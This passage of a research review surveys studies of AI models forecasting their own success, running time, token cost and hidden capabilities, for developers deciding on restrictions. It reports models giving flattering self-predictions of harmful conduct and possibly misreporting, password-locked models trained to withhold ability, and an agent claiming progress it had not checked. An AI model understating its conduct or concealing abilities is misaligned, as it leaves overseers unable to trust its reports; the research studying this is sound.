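The prompt lowered GPT's estimates for successful and failed tasks alike. Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more for the failed tasks, which suggests that they had found real faults, but with so few tasks these differences could be due to chance (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude).

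If the bug-finding prompt only lowers the estimates, a tester can do the same thing with arithmetic. The researchers applied Platt scaling to GPT's ordinary reviews, replacing each stated probability s with 1/(1 + e^−(as + b)), where the numbers a and b are chosen to fit known outcomes. They compared the results using expected calibration error, which sorts the forecasts into groups by stated probability and averages the gap between stated and observed success across the groups. The bug-finding prompt reduced GPT's error from 0.42 to 0.30, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.01.

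That figure makes the forecasts look more useful than they are. Like subtracting a constant, the formula leaves their order unchanged (as long as a is positive), so the AUROC stays at 0.58. Because the forecasts barely separate successes from failures, the corrected ones must mostly lie close to 35%, GPT's overall success rate. Kaddour and colleagues do not say whether they fitted a and b on the same 100 tasks they used for scoring. If they did, the error on new tasks would probably be larger.

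Neither method fully helps someone deciding whether to restrict a system. The bug-finding reviewer needs a finished patch, so it can help only after the system has tried the task. Recalibration can work in advance, but only with a record of outcomes on similar tasks.

### Small and large models on terminal tasks

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared three models' predictions of their own success on two sets of tasks that an agent completes by typing commands into a computer terminal, such as repairing a code repository or configuring a system. The models were GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion, and Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training on terminal tasks. Each model estimated its probability of success five times from the text of the task alone, and the researchers averaged the estimates. The model then made 32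 separate attempts at each task so that they could measure its success rate.

The table gives the results for TBLite, the easier set. Each predicted rate is the actual rate plus the overconfidence that Suvarna and colleagues report.

| Model | Predicted success | Actual success per attempt | Overconfidence | Tasks solved at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 86% | 73% | 13 points | 92% |
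| Tmax-9B | 77% | 55% | 22 points | 84% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 42% | 38 points | 85% |

On the harder set, Terminal-Bench 2.1, overconfidence was 15 points for GLM-5.2, 24 for Tmax-9B and 41 for Qwen3.5-9B. That is only two or three points more than on the easier set, even though Tmax's success rate fell from 55% to 32% and Qwen's from 42% to 22%. The models evidently lowered their forecasts to account for most of the added difficulty. A correction measured on the easier set would have removed most of the overconfidence on the harder one. This is encouraging for recalibration, though both sets contain the same general kind of work.

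Suvarna and colleagues conclude that small models are worse calibrated. Part of the difference is arithmetic, since a model that succeeds 73% of the time can't be overconfident by more than 27 percentage points. On the easier set, overconfidence was about half of the maximum possible for both GLM-5.2 and Tmax-9B, and about two thirds for Qwen. GLM's Brier score of 0.21 was the best of the three, but it would have scored slightly better, about 0.20, by always forecasting its average success rate.

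The two small models also show that a forecast can miss an improvement. Further training raised success from 42% to 55% on the easier set and from 22% to 32% on the harder one, but the predicted rates fell from 80% to 77% and from about 63% to about 56%. A developer who watched only the self-forecasts would have thought the model had become slightly weaker.

GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of solving a task that involved authentication over a network connection. GLM solved it in 26 of 32 attempts, and Qwen never did. The researchers chose this task as an illustration, and in their other example Qwen's prediction was much closer, at 18% for a task it solved once in 32 attempts.

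In the table, each predicted rate is only five to seven percentage points below the share of tasks that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts, which the researchers did not ask it to predict. This closeness may be a coincidence, but the share matters for restriction because an attacker who can retry easily needs only one success. Succeeding with more attempts is a simple form of latent capability, and a forecast that is far too high for a single attempt may be about right for many.

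### Optimism during a research project

Research tasks can take much longer than these, and an agent may have no quick way to tell whether it is on the right track. For *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five AI research papers from 2025, removed each paper's new method from its code, and left the data, scoring programs and older methods for comparison. An agent then had 12 to 24 hours to invent something better than the older methods. An agent running on GPT-5 succeeded in one of 15 runs. In that run it also beat the original paper's method, so its low success rate did not mean it lacked the ability.

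In one of the failed runs, on a reinforcement learning problem, the agent had a hint describing the main idea of the original paper. It planned to train a program to generate extra practice data, but the program never generated any. Meanwhile, the agent wrote "Returns should improve substantially" when returns were near zero, and later "Pipeline is in strong state" when its average return was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the older method. The agent made each remark after changing some code or starting a job, but before testing whether the change worked.

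The remarks have no probabilities attached, so nobody can score them, and Garikaparthi and colleagues chose them because they were striking. But they suggest that forecasts during long work can go wrong because the agent is mistaken about what has already happened. In another run, an agent using Anthropic's Claude Code waited for a training job that had crashed. Over eight hours it checked the log at least six times and noticed that the file had not changed since 12:57, but decided that the output was probably delayed. Such an agent would give a poor forecast even if it judged its own skill very well.

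### Forecasts of time and cost

Agents can also forecast how long a task will take them and how much computation it will use. These forecasts would matter to a developer who wanted to restrict an agent by limiting its running time or budget.

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three recent models how many minutes each of 222 tasks would take them, and measured the actual times in separate runs with no time limit. This kept the agents from slowing down or hurrying to match their forecasts. The typical miss is the geometric mean of the factor by which each forecast was too high or too low.

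| Model | Median forecast | Median actual time | Forecasts that were too high | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 min | 6 min | 83% | 3.8× |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 min | 10 min | 66% | 2.9× |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 min | 13 min | 63% | 2.6× |

Sol usually overestimates how long its work will take, whereas people tend to underestimate how long theirs will. A developer who used Sol's forecasts to set a time limit, hoping to stop it before it could finish a task, would therefore usually set the limit far too high.

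The models' forecasts followed the length of the task, so the identical medians don't seem to come from a stock answer. The researchers fitted the equation log F = α + β log T, where F is the forecast and T is the actual time. If β is 1, a task that takes twice as long gets a forecast twice as long. β was 0.89 for Sol and Fable and 1.12 for Astra. Sol's forecasts were consistently about three times too high, so dividing them by three would remove much of the error. Fable's were only 1.3 times too high overall, but its typical miss was a factor of 2.6. Most of its error varies from task to task, so no uniform correction can remove it.

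Controlling running time is a different skill. When the instructions told Astra how long to work, it typically missed the target by a factor of only 1.18, although it sometimes got that close by finishing early and sleeping until the time was up.

*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) reports larger errors. Forecasts were four to seven times too high, and models often predicted minutes for tasks that took seconds. When models compared two tasks and the one that looked more complex was faster, they picked the slower task no more often than chance. The forecasts in *AgentTime* may therefore have followed task length because longer tasks usually look more complex.

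*TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' forecasts of their own token use with those of an outside predictor, a statistical model trained on records of completed runs. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4's forecasts before starting were off by 152,000 tokens on average, and the predictor's were off by 144,000. Both then updated their forecasts after each call to the agent's model, using information from the same run, but GPT-5.4's forecasts improved less. Its average error fell to 126,000 tokens, while the predictor's fell to 80,000.

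The agents were also overconfident in their cost forecasts. Ouyang and colleagues asked for ranges that should contain the true figure 90% of the time. The ranges GPT-5.4 gave before starting work contained it 52.7% of the time, compared with 82.0% for the outside predictor's. Ouyang and colleagues cite a finding by Bai and colleagues that token use can vary up to 30-fold between runs of the same task, so even a perfect forecaster would often have to give a very wide range.

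## Is the forecast about this model, or about AI systems in general?

The statistical predictor in the token-use study forecast GPT-5.4's token use slightly better than GPT-5.4 did, without querying the model. If outsiders can usually match a system's forecast about itself, there is little reason to ask the system. A developer could instead ask another model or look up how similar models did, and those sources would have less stake in whether the system is restricted. The system's own answer would be special if it had privileged access, meaning information about itself that outsiders can't get.

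Accuracy alone does not prove that a model has special access to information about itself. But a self-forecast that is only as accurate as an outsider's can still be useful, because the two may make different mistakes, and their average can then be more accurate than either. Researchers therefore have to check whether a self-forecast is more accurate than an outsider's and, if it isn't, whether combining the two improves on the outsider's forecast.

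Forecasting a model's success also requires predicting what it will answer and judging whether that answer is right. For a question with a definite answer, the chance of success is the sum, over every possible answer a, of P(the model answers a) × P(a is right). A model may predict its own answer better than any outsider can, since its own network will produce it. But this gives the model no special advantage in judging whether the answer is right, and a better-informed outsider will judge that more reliably. Much of the apparent conflict in the evidence comes from experiments that test different factors in this product.

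### Models trained to predict their own answers

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested only whether a model can predict its own responses. Each question quoted a prompt and asked about the model's response to it. For example, a question might quote the start of a Wikipedia sentence and ask what the second character of the model's continuation would be, or quote a sequence of numbers and ask whether the model's next number would be even. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. In a separate session, the researchers gave it the prompt itself and compared its response with its prediction.

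Before training, the models' predictions were about as accurate as always guessing the most common reply. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and fine-tuned other models on the same number of examples of that model's behaviour. On sets of prompts left out of the training, each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other models did. If the examples had been the models' only source of information, the more capable model should have predicted better regardless of which model it was predicting.

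| Predictor | Accuracy on Llama 3.1 70B's behaviour | Accuracy on GPT-4o's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

More data would probably not have enabled GPT-4o to predict Llama as well as Llama predicted itself, since GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. But the advantage of self-prediction depends on the model. GPT-3.5 predicted itself less than one percentage point better than other models predicted it.

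The self-forecasts also reflected how much the answers varied. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. A well-calibrated forecast of the second letter would give "a" a probability of 70%. Although the training examples contained only the most likely answer to each prompt, training Llama on its own behaviour cut its average error in these probabilities from 23.0 points to 8.7 in a test with sequences of animals. Training on another model's behaviour cut the error only to 21.3.

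The forecasts also shifted when the model's behaviour changed. Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o to predict its own behaviour, then trained it further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The further training changed its answers to other prompts but included no new examples of forecasts. On prompts where its answer had changed, its forecasts matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

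The researchers suggest that a model makes these forecasts by self-simulation. Its network works out the answer internally and then reads off the property it was asked about, such as the second letter. That would explain why the method failed on longer responses, which a network probably can't compute in full before it starts its reply. The models did no better than guessing the most common reply when they had to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story, or the length of their response.

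An agent's work on a software task is far longer than a film review. If privileged access comes from self-simulation, a model would have it mainly for short answers, which anyone can get by running the model, and would lack it for long tasks. A forecast would save the most on long tasks, because they are expensive to run.

The advantage of self-prediction also disappeared on one question about behaviour. Binder and colleagues trained Llama to predict whether it would switch its answer when a user asked, "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, was right 76.5%.

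### Detecting an altered state

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tried a more direct approach in 2025, which *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes and criticises. The prompt told a Claude model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its "mind". On some trials, the researcher added a pattern representing a concept to the model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes text. Claude reported an injection on a fair number of these trials and rarely on the others. The prompt was the same in both cases, so nobody could have told them apart by reading it.

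Singh and colleagues suspected that the models were detecting only that something was unusual. They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, with lines such as "You are obsessed with X", without changing the activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's result, but they also reported injections on many of the text-only trials. The researchers then added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama did little better than chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The Claude model that Lindsey used was not available outside Anthropic, so these results don't show how it would have done. They also don't show that the open models lack all insight into their own states, since a model could probably learn to tell the two kinds of manipulation apart.

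Singh and colleagues also set a stricter condition. They call a report introspective only if the model represents its own state and does not merely react to it. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some number passes a threshold could be highly accurate without monitoring itself in any meaningful sense. This condition matters less for a restriction decision, because a forecast from such a crude rule would still be useful if outsiders could not make it. A standard that Singh and colleagues cite from Song and colleagues is closer to the practical question, because it requires a self-report to be more reliable than anything a third party could produce with the same computation or less.

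In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for an internal sign of whether a self-report has a real connection to what it describes. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to choose products for 100 fictional characters, each with preferences that the researchers had drawn at random. One character might care a lot about a washing machine's noise and little about its price. The training included choices but no descriptions of the preferences.

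Early in training, the model's choices already tracked the hidden preferences well, with a correlation of 0.82, but its descriptions of the preferences hardly matched its choices (0.25). Later the two figures rose to 0.92 and 0.83. So the model learned to describe its preferences without training on descriptions, but only long after it had learned to act on them. Smaller Qwen3 models learned the choices but never learned to describe them without such training, and by the end the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions tended to describe the opposite of what they chose.

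Atkinson and colleagues then measured which parts of the network mattered for choosing and which for describing. In 32 pairs of models, one accurate about itself and one not, these parts overlapped much more in the accurate models (a similarity of 0.34 against 0.08). The accurate descriptions aren't evidence of privileged access, since an observer can work out the preferences from the choices, as the researchers did. But a similar measurement might show, before anyone can check the outcome, whether a forecast draws on the ability it describes. That would be most useful for latent and future capabilities. So far the method has worked on invented preferences in models built for the experiment.

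### Predicting another model's right answers

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) ran a swap like Binder's for correctness, fine-tuning Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict their own and each other's results on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The predictor was given the question and the answer in one version, and only the question in the other. Only the second version is a forecast. The table gives the AUROC for each combination.

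| Predictor | Llama's results, answer shown | Llama's results, question only | Qwen's results, answer shown | Qwen's results, question only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 0.788 | 0.747 | 0.784 | 0.732 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.875 | 0.753 | 0.838 | 0.763 |

Once the predictor can see the answer, being able to anticipate it gives no advantage, and the predictor only needs to judge whether it is right. Qwen is stronger on the exam material than Llama (it gets 83.5% of the questions right, against Llama's 78.3%), and it was much better at judging Llama's answers. The two models predicted Llama's results almost equally well when they saw only the question.

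Xiao and colleagues illustrate this near tie using accuracy, the share of results that each predictor called correctly. Llama predicted its own results with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. Accuracy is less informative than the AUROC here because Llama gets about 78% of the questions right, so a predictor that always said "correct" would have scored about the same.

Even the AUROC for one target could hide a small advantage for self-prediction, because Qwen is the better predictor overall. Subtracting the average of the two cross-predictions from the average of the two self-predictions cancels out that difference. For the question-only results, this gives (0.747 + 0.763)/2 − (0.753 + 0.732)/2, or about 0.013. The same calculation for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B gives 0.009. The models may have slight privileged access, but the advantage is only about 0.01 AUROC and,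 with roughly 3,500 test questions, could easily be noise. According to Binder and colleagues, an earlier swap in the Kadavath study, using models of GPT-3's generation, had mixed but generally positive results.

Xiao and colleagues found that training on many models' results predicted whether a model's answers were correct better than training on that model's results alone. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the combined results of eight models, including its own. It judged Qwen3-8B's answers with an AUROC of 0.867, against 0.835 for a copy trained only on Qwen3-8B's results. It also did better on Phi-3-mini, a model missing from its training data, than a predictor trained specifically on Phi-3-mini (0.876 against 0.853). In a version that saw only the question and the chosen option, leaving out the name of the model that had answered lowered the AUROC by just 0.005.

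In all these comparisons the predictor had an answer to judge, so they concern reviewing answers more than forecasting. But when the predictors had only the question, the one trained on many models was still about two percentage points more accurate than those trained on a single model. What makes a question hard for one of these models mostly makes it hard for the others too.

### Taking the model out of the question

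Those predictors needed thousands of examples. Blandfort and Pawar instead tested what models say about themselves without special training, and across a much wider range of behaviour. They used six small and medium-sized models and three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). They ran each frontier model with and without reasoning, for a total of twelve entries.

One of their nine evaluations measured ability, as accuracy on MMLU. The other eight measured conduct. Four tested whether a model drops a correct answer when the user objects, picks an answer it believes is wrong to earn more points, lies under pressure, or treats people differently by demographic group. The rest tested whether it would use a forbidden tool, break an airline's rules for a customer, transfer the customer to a human, or blackmail someone in a staged scenario.

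Each evaluation has multiple conditions, such as the subjects of the MMLU exam. The researchers measured how often each model showed the behaviour in each condition, collected predictions of these rates, and calculated the correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation. The score therefore reflects how well a predictor identifies the conditions in which a model shows the behaviour more or less often, not how accurately it predicts the overall rate.

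| Source of the prediction | All evaluations | MMLU accuracy only |
|---|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description | +0.04 | +0.06 |
| The model about AI agents in general, from a description | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| The model about itself, given its record on other conditions | +0.19 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 about the model, given the same record | +0.28 | +0.19 |
| The model about itself, given the exact test items | +0.24 | +0.43 |
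| The model about AI agents in general, given the exact items | +0.28 | +0.40 |
| Other models about themselves, given the exact items (average) | +0.35 | +0.62 |
| Other models' measured behaviour (average) | +0.53 | +0.83 |

When the models were given only a description of the test, their predictions about themselves were almost unrelated to what they did. For example, Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never drop a correct answer under pushback, whatever the subject. Seeing the exact test items improved the predictions considerably, but it helped about as much when the models were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves. The difference was 0.03 in favour of the general question (95% interval from 0.10 in its favour to 0.03 against).

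The averages in the last two rows have an advantage because averaging several predictions removes some of their random error. Blandfort and Pawar also made a fairer comparison, scoring each model's answers about itself against every model's behaviour. The score was +0.27 for the model's own behaviour and +0.25 for other models' behaviour. The gap should have been much wider if the models had been describing themselves in particular.

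A model's past results were no more useful to the model itself than to other models. Claude Sonnet 4 made better predictions from a model's record than the model did, but that may be because Sonnet is a better analyst. To control for this, the researchers had six models each read the records of all six. The models' predictions scored +0.24 from their own record and +0.25 from another model's.

Blandfort and Pawar tested whether self-forecasts add anything to an outside view by calculating how well they tracked the part of a model's behaviour that the other models' average did not explain. Self-forecasts based on a description added nothing detectable. Those based on the exact items had a small correlation with the unexplained part (+0.12), mainly on demographic bias and on giving in to pushback. Some of this correlation probably comes from reading the items well, which another model could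 also do. On each evaluation, combining the self-forecasts with the other models' average did only about as well as the better of the two alone.

More capable models didn't clearly do better. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the frontier models' self-reports scored 0.02 higher than the small models', with an interval (−0.12 to +0.17) wide enough to include a useful improvement. Across all twelve entries, self-report scores tended to rise with MMLU accuracy (a correlation of 0.48), but with so few models this could well be chance (p ≈ 0.12). The frontier models were somewhat better at working from the exact items when they could reason first, but their answers about AI agents in general improved as well.

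Blandfort and Pawar think models learn a general picture of AI assistants from text about them, and that ordinary training gives a model little reward for tracking its own tendencies. This fits the long-task results of Kaddour and colleagues, in which three models' forecasts mostly agreed and were usually wrong together.

### What the activations hold

A model's activations might contain information about its limits that is missing from its stated forecast. Researchers can look for this with a question-only probe, a small classifier that uses the activations from after the model has processed the question, but before it writes anything, to predict whether its answer will be right. The extra output that Kadavath and colleagues trained works in much the same way.

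Training improves models' predictions of their own correctness. In the experiments by Xiao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B's confidence in its own answers had an AUROC of only 0.565 before training. After fine-tuning on its own record, it reached 0.730 from the question alone. But Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on the same record, reached 0.737 when predicting Qwen's results. Both models had learned from the training which questions Qwen gets right, and Qwen had no extra information about itself that made it the better predictor.

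Singh and colleagues give another reason for caution. In a study by Ji-An and colleagues, models learned from examples in the prompt to predict labels that the experimenters had computed from the models' own activations. A simple classifier that saw only the input words, before the network had processed them, predicted the labels equally well, so the result doesn't establish that the models had access to their activations. When Singh and colleagues used labels unrelated to the text's meaning, the models' accuracy dropped to only slightly above that of always choosing the more common label.

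Singh and colleagues found the same problem in a study of conflicting beliefs by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. In that study, the prompt might claim that the capital of France is Rome, and the model had to predict how strongly its network would favour Paris or Rome. A classifier that saw only two of the names matched or beat the models. Singh and colleagues suspect that it relied on simple properties such as how common the names are. A question-only probe could easily rely on such properties too, because questions about obscure people are hard for every model.

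Anyone who cites a probe as evidence of privileged access should compare it with a classifier given only the text and with a probe on another model's activations. Even a probe that beat both would support reading the model's activations, not asking the model for a forecast. A developer can run a probe without the model's cooperation, so in practice it is an outside predictor with unusually good data.

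### A flattering shift

Asking a model about itself changes its answer, even if it doesn't make the answer more specific. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, Blandfort and Pawar found that predicted rates were 0.15 lower when the question was about the model than when it was about AI agents in general. When the model was shown the exact items, the difference was 0.09. They conclude that nobody should take a statement such as "I would not" as reassurance.

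They recommend asking about AI agents in general instead. This removes much of the downward bias but doesn't make individual predictions more accurate. When models could see the items, their predictions about AI agents missed the measured rate by 0.24 on average, and their predictions about themselves missed it by 0.23. The more flattering predictions, those about the model itself, were sometimes closer to the truth. When models predicted from a description how often they would pick a wrong answer for extra points, their average prediction for themselves was 0.02 too low, whereas their average for AI agents in general was 0.31 too high.

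On MMLU, where a higher rate is better, the shift went the other way. Given only a description, models underestimated their own accuracy by 0.08 and that of AI agents in general by 0.15. When they could see the questions, they overestimated both, by 0.07 and 0.05 respectively. The models therefore rated themselves above AI agents in general, but only slightly once they could see the questions.

The size of the shift also depends on how incriminating the question sounds. In a preliminary test, Blandfort and Pawar added a full description of the measurement, which made it clear that the behaviour was choosing a wrong answer for points. A Gemini model's average prediction dropped from 0.75 to zero, and a DeepSeek model's dropped from 0.44 to 0.08. Similar detail slightly improved predictions of MMLU accuracy. The study could not fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

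### Ability and conduct

Finding no privileged access means little if a model's results follow nearly the same pattern as other models' results. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the model-specific share of the variation as 1 − (r/c)², where r is the correlation between one model's measured rates and the average of the other models' rates, and c is the highest correlation that the measurement noise allows. For MMLU accuracy the result was about 0.04, which means r was 98% of c. The relative difficulty of subjects was almost the same across models, so even a perfect forecast of one model's accuracy could have improved only slightly on the average of the other models.

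The result for breaking the airline's rules was about 0.97, so nearly all the reliable variation was specific to the model. Yet the models' predictions about themselves scored only +0.01 when they were given a description and +0.11 when they could see the starting situation. This is stronger evidence than the MMLU result that the models lack self-knowledge, although it comes from seven conditions per model and from long conversations that would be hard for anyone to predict.

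The 4% figure applies to whole subjects. Two models with the same chemistry score may fail on different questions, and an average over 20 questions hides the difference. The swap by Xiao and colleagues worked question by question, so it could have detected a model's knowledge of which questions it would fail, but it found little, if any.

A side experiment by Blandfort and Pawar suggests where such a trace might come from. Six models read MMLU questions and predicted how well a named model would do on them. Their predictions fitted their own results (+0.28) better than the named model's (+0.21). Reading a question may start some of the processing needed to answer it, and the difficulty of that processing may then affect the forecast, whichever model it is about. The model would be using information about itself to predict how any model would do, so a question about AI agents in general would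 elicit that information just as well. This result comes from preliminary data, however. In the same data, models seemed to predict their own MMLU results better than other models' by 0.17, but that advantage shrank to 0.03 in the final test.

Only the correctness swaps and the MMLU evaluation concern whether a system will succeed, and they all used short questions with known answers. Binder and colleagues mostly tested whether a model can predict features of its next output, whether or not that output is correct. Atkinson's experiment concerned preferences, and Lindsey's concerned a model's state at a given moment. The flattering shift of 0.15 comes entirely from evaluations of conduct, so it does not show that models understate dangerous abilities. None of the nine evaluations measured an ability like finding flaws in well-defended software, where a model might raise its forecast because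 the skill is impressive or lower it because using the skill sounds harmful.

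## Can a model know of abilities it has not yet shown?

A forecast of latent capability is about what a model could do under changed conditions, such as a better prompt or a new tool, whereas the forecasts compared so far were about its behavior under current conditions. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does a task well across representative inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A prompt that supplies the ability itself doesn't count. For example, to test whether a model can translate French words, a tester may tell it to imitate a professional translator but may not paste in a dictionary.

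Latent capability is broader than possession in this sense. The information a model would need to forecast the improvement depends on what keeps the capability hidden. The last two columns of the table are inferences from how language models work, and experiments have tested only some of them.

| What keeps it hidden | What the model would have to know | Help from training text | Help from internal signals |
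|---|---|---|---|
| A poor prompt | Which prompt works better, and its success rate with that prompt | Advice on prompting, results for other models | Little, until the model runs on the better prompt |
| Missing tools | What the tool would return, and how well it would use the result | Accounts of tools and of agents using them | Perhaps a sign that it lacks the answer |
| Too few attempts | Its success rate per attempt on each task | General difficulty of the tasks | Plausible, since the same network makes every attempt |
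| Lack of a little fine-tuning | How the training would change its network | Published training results | Doubtful, since the changed network does not exist yet |
| A learned habit of withholding | That it has the habit, and its success rate without it | Almost none about this model | Plausible, if the network represents the habit |

### Prompts and tools

Perez and colleagues found that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated, which Greenblatt and colleagues cite as a naturally occurring case of a poor prompt. The researchers detected the effect by comparing answers to different users. A model in a single conversation cannot make that comparison, so it would have to know about the effect from another source.

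*To Call or Not to Call* (2026) measured how much a tool helped models by running them on every question once without it and once with it. It also asked the models whether they knew the answer or needed help, and recorded whether they called the tool when calling it was optional. For gpt-oss-120b on questions about named entities, the questions where the tool helped only partly overlapped with those where the model said it needed help or chose to call the tool.

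Asking a model to assess itself can also change what it does. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026), models that first had to assess their need for a tool changed their decision about whether to call it on up to nearly half of the samples. The tasks were simple (arithmetic with a calculator and factual questions with a search tool), but the finding is a good reason to collect a model's forecast and its attempt in separate sessions.

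These judgements are about whether to use a tool on a single question. A developer deciding whether to give a model network access would want to know the model's success rates with and without it, but no published study seems to have asked models for both.

### More attempts and more thinking

Success over repeated attempts is, in principle, the easiest case to predict. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that could forecast p accurately for each task would need no further self-knowledge to predict this chance.

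However, an average success rate doesn't determine how many tasks a model can solve with repeated attempts. Suppose a model succeeds on 10% of its attempts across a set of tasks. With 32 attempts per task, it will solve about 97% of the tasks at least once if each has a 10% success rate, but only 10% if it always solves a tenth of them and never solves the rest. Real task sets fall between these two cases. On the mathematics problems in *HARP* (2024), the share solved at least once rose from 57.3% with one attempt to 85.7% with 64. Choosing the most common of the 64 answers gave only 66.3%, so much of the gain depends on being able to recognise a correct answer. An attacker often can, by checking whether the attack worked.

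Small probabilities cause another problem. A task with a 0.1% success rate per attempt has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts, but a model that must forecast the rate as a whole-number percentage would have to round it to 0. Testers can get around this by running some attempts and extrapolating, though the prediction then comes from outside the model. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a statistical method for extrapolating from a limited number of samples, partly because attacks on AI systems that usually fail on a single try may succeed after many.

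In *Adaptive Inference-Time Compute* (2024), a model estimated the probability that its current answer was at least as good as another sample would be, and sampling stopped once the estimate was high enough. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, this reached 90.8% accuracy with an average of 4.1 samples. Always taking four samples reached 88.9%, and always taking sixteen reached 91.0%. A stopping rule based on a reward model, which scores answers, reached 89.0% with the same average of 4.1 samples. The model's estimates were therefore useful for deciding which problems needed more samples, but the model made them after producing an answer, on problems it mostly got right the first time.

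The effect of extra thinking time is harder to forecast because it can also lower accuracy. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) separates the probability that a model would be right if it stopped now from the probability that it will be right at the end. If the first is 0.7 and the second is 0.6, more thinking will lower accuracy by ten percentage points on average. To predict this drop, the model would have to forecast both probabilities, not just the final one.

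Growing confidence is also not a reliable sign that thinking is helping. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes gpt-oss-20b starting out unsure of a fact, inventing supporting details as it reasoned, and becoming confident enough to give a wrong answer. No one seems to have tested whether models can predict the benefit of longer thinking before they start.

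### A little fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can sometimes bring out an ability with very little data. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, trained a small Qwen model to predict how an AI judge would score its answers. Training on only 160 distinct examples raised its agreement with the judge from 0.50 to 0.61 on one test set, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The untrained model had already predicted the scores well above chance, so the researchers argue that training mostly brought out an ability it already had. The model would have needed to know how brief training would change its own network to forecast that gain.

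A model could get part of this knowledge from its training text, which includes many reports of training runs. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed language models the settings, code and first 20% of real training runs and asked them to predict the rest. The study's skill score is 0 for repeating the last observed value and 1 for a perfect forecast. On smooth loss curves, which track a model's training error, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66, compared with 0.62 for the best curve-fitting method. On the noisier reward curves of reinforcement learning, the best language model scored 0.43, compared with 0.13 for the best curve-fitting method in the main comparison. No method reliably identified runs that would later fail.

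Predictions made before any training are weaker. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), five frontier models predicted how much their own experimental ideas would change the result of a training run. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, explained about half of the variance (R² = 0.49). Training can improve such predictions. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on past ideas raised its accuracy in predicting which research ideas would work from 51.9% to 77%.

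In all three studies, the models predicted the results of training in general. None predicted its own gains from fine-tuning, and no published study seems to have tested such predictions. A model might predict its gains fairly well from general knowledge of training, but any other model trained on the relevant literature would have the same knowledge.

### Password-locked models

Researchers can know how much ability a model is withholding if they trained it to withhold. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned models to give a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. For instance, a programming model with 7 billion parameters learned to write code like a model with 1 billion when the password was missing. A tester without the password would see only the weak performance, but the researchers could add the password and measure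 the real ability.

They used these models to test elicitation. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. Demonstrations in one subject often unlocked performance in others, even when each subject had its own password. Fine-tuning on poor demonstrations left the models well below their true level. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a check on whether answers are right, often worked too. However, it made little progress in mathematics when the imitated model was so weak that the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to learn from.

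Locked models would also allow a direct test of self-forecasts. A tester could ask a locked model, without the password, what share of a set of problems it would solve at its best, then add the password and count the problems it solves. The count would settle whether the forecast was right, which a failed attempt at elicitation would not.

The test would need a control, and the best candidate is a second model fine-tuned only on the weak answers. If the locked model's forecast were no higher than the control's, the result would be ambiguous. The locked model might not know of its hidden ability, or it might be imitating the weak model's forecast even though its network represents its real ability. The second explanation is possible because Greenblatt and colleagues found that locking spread to subjects outside the locking data, so it might spread to forecasts as well.

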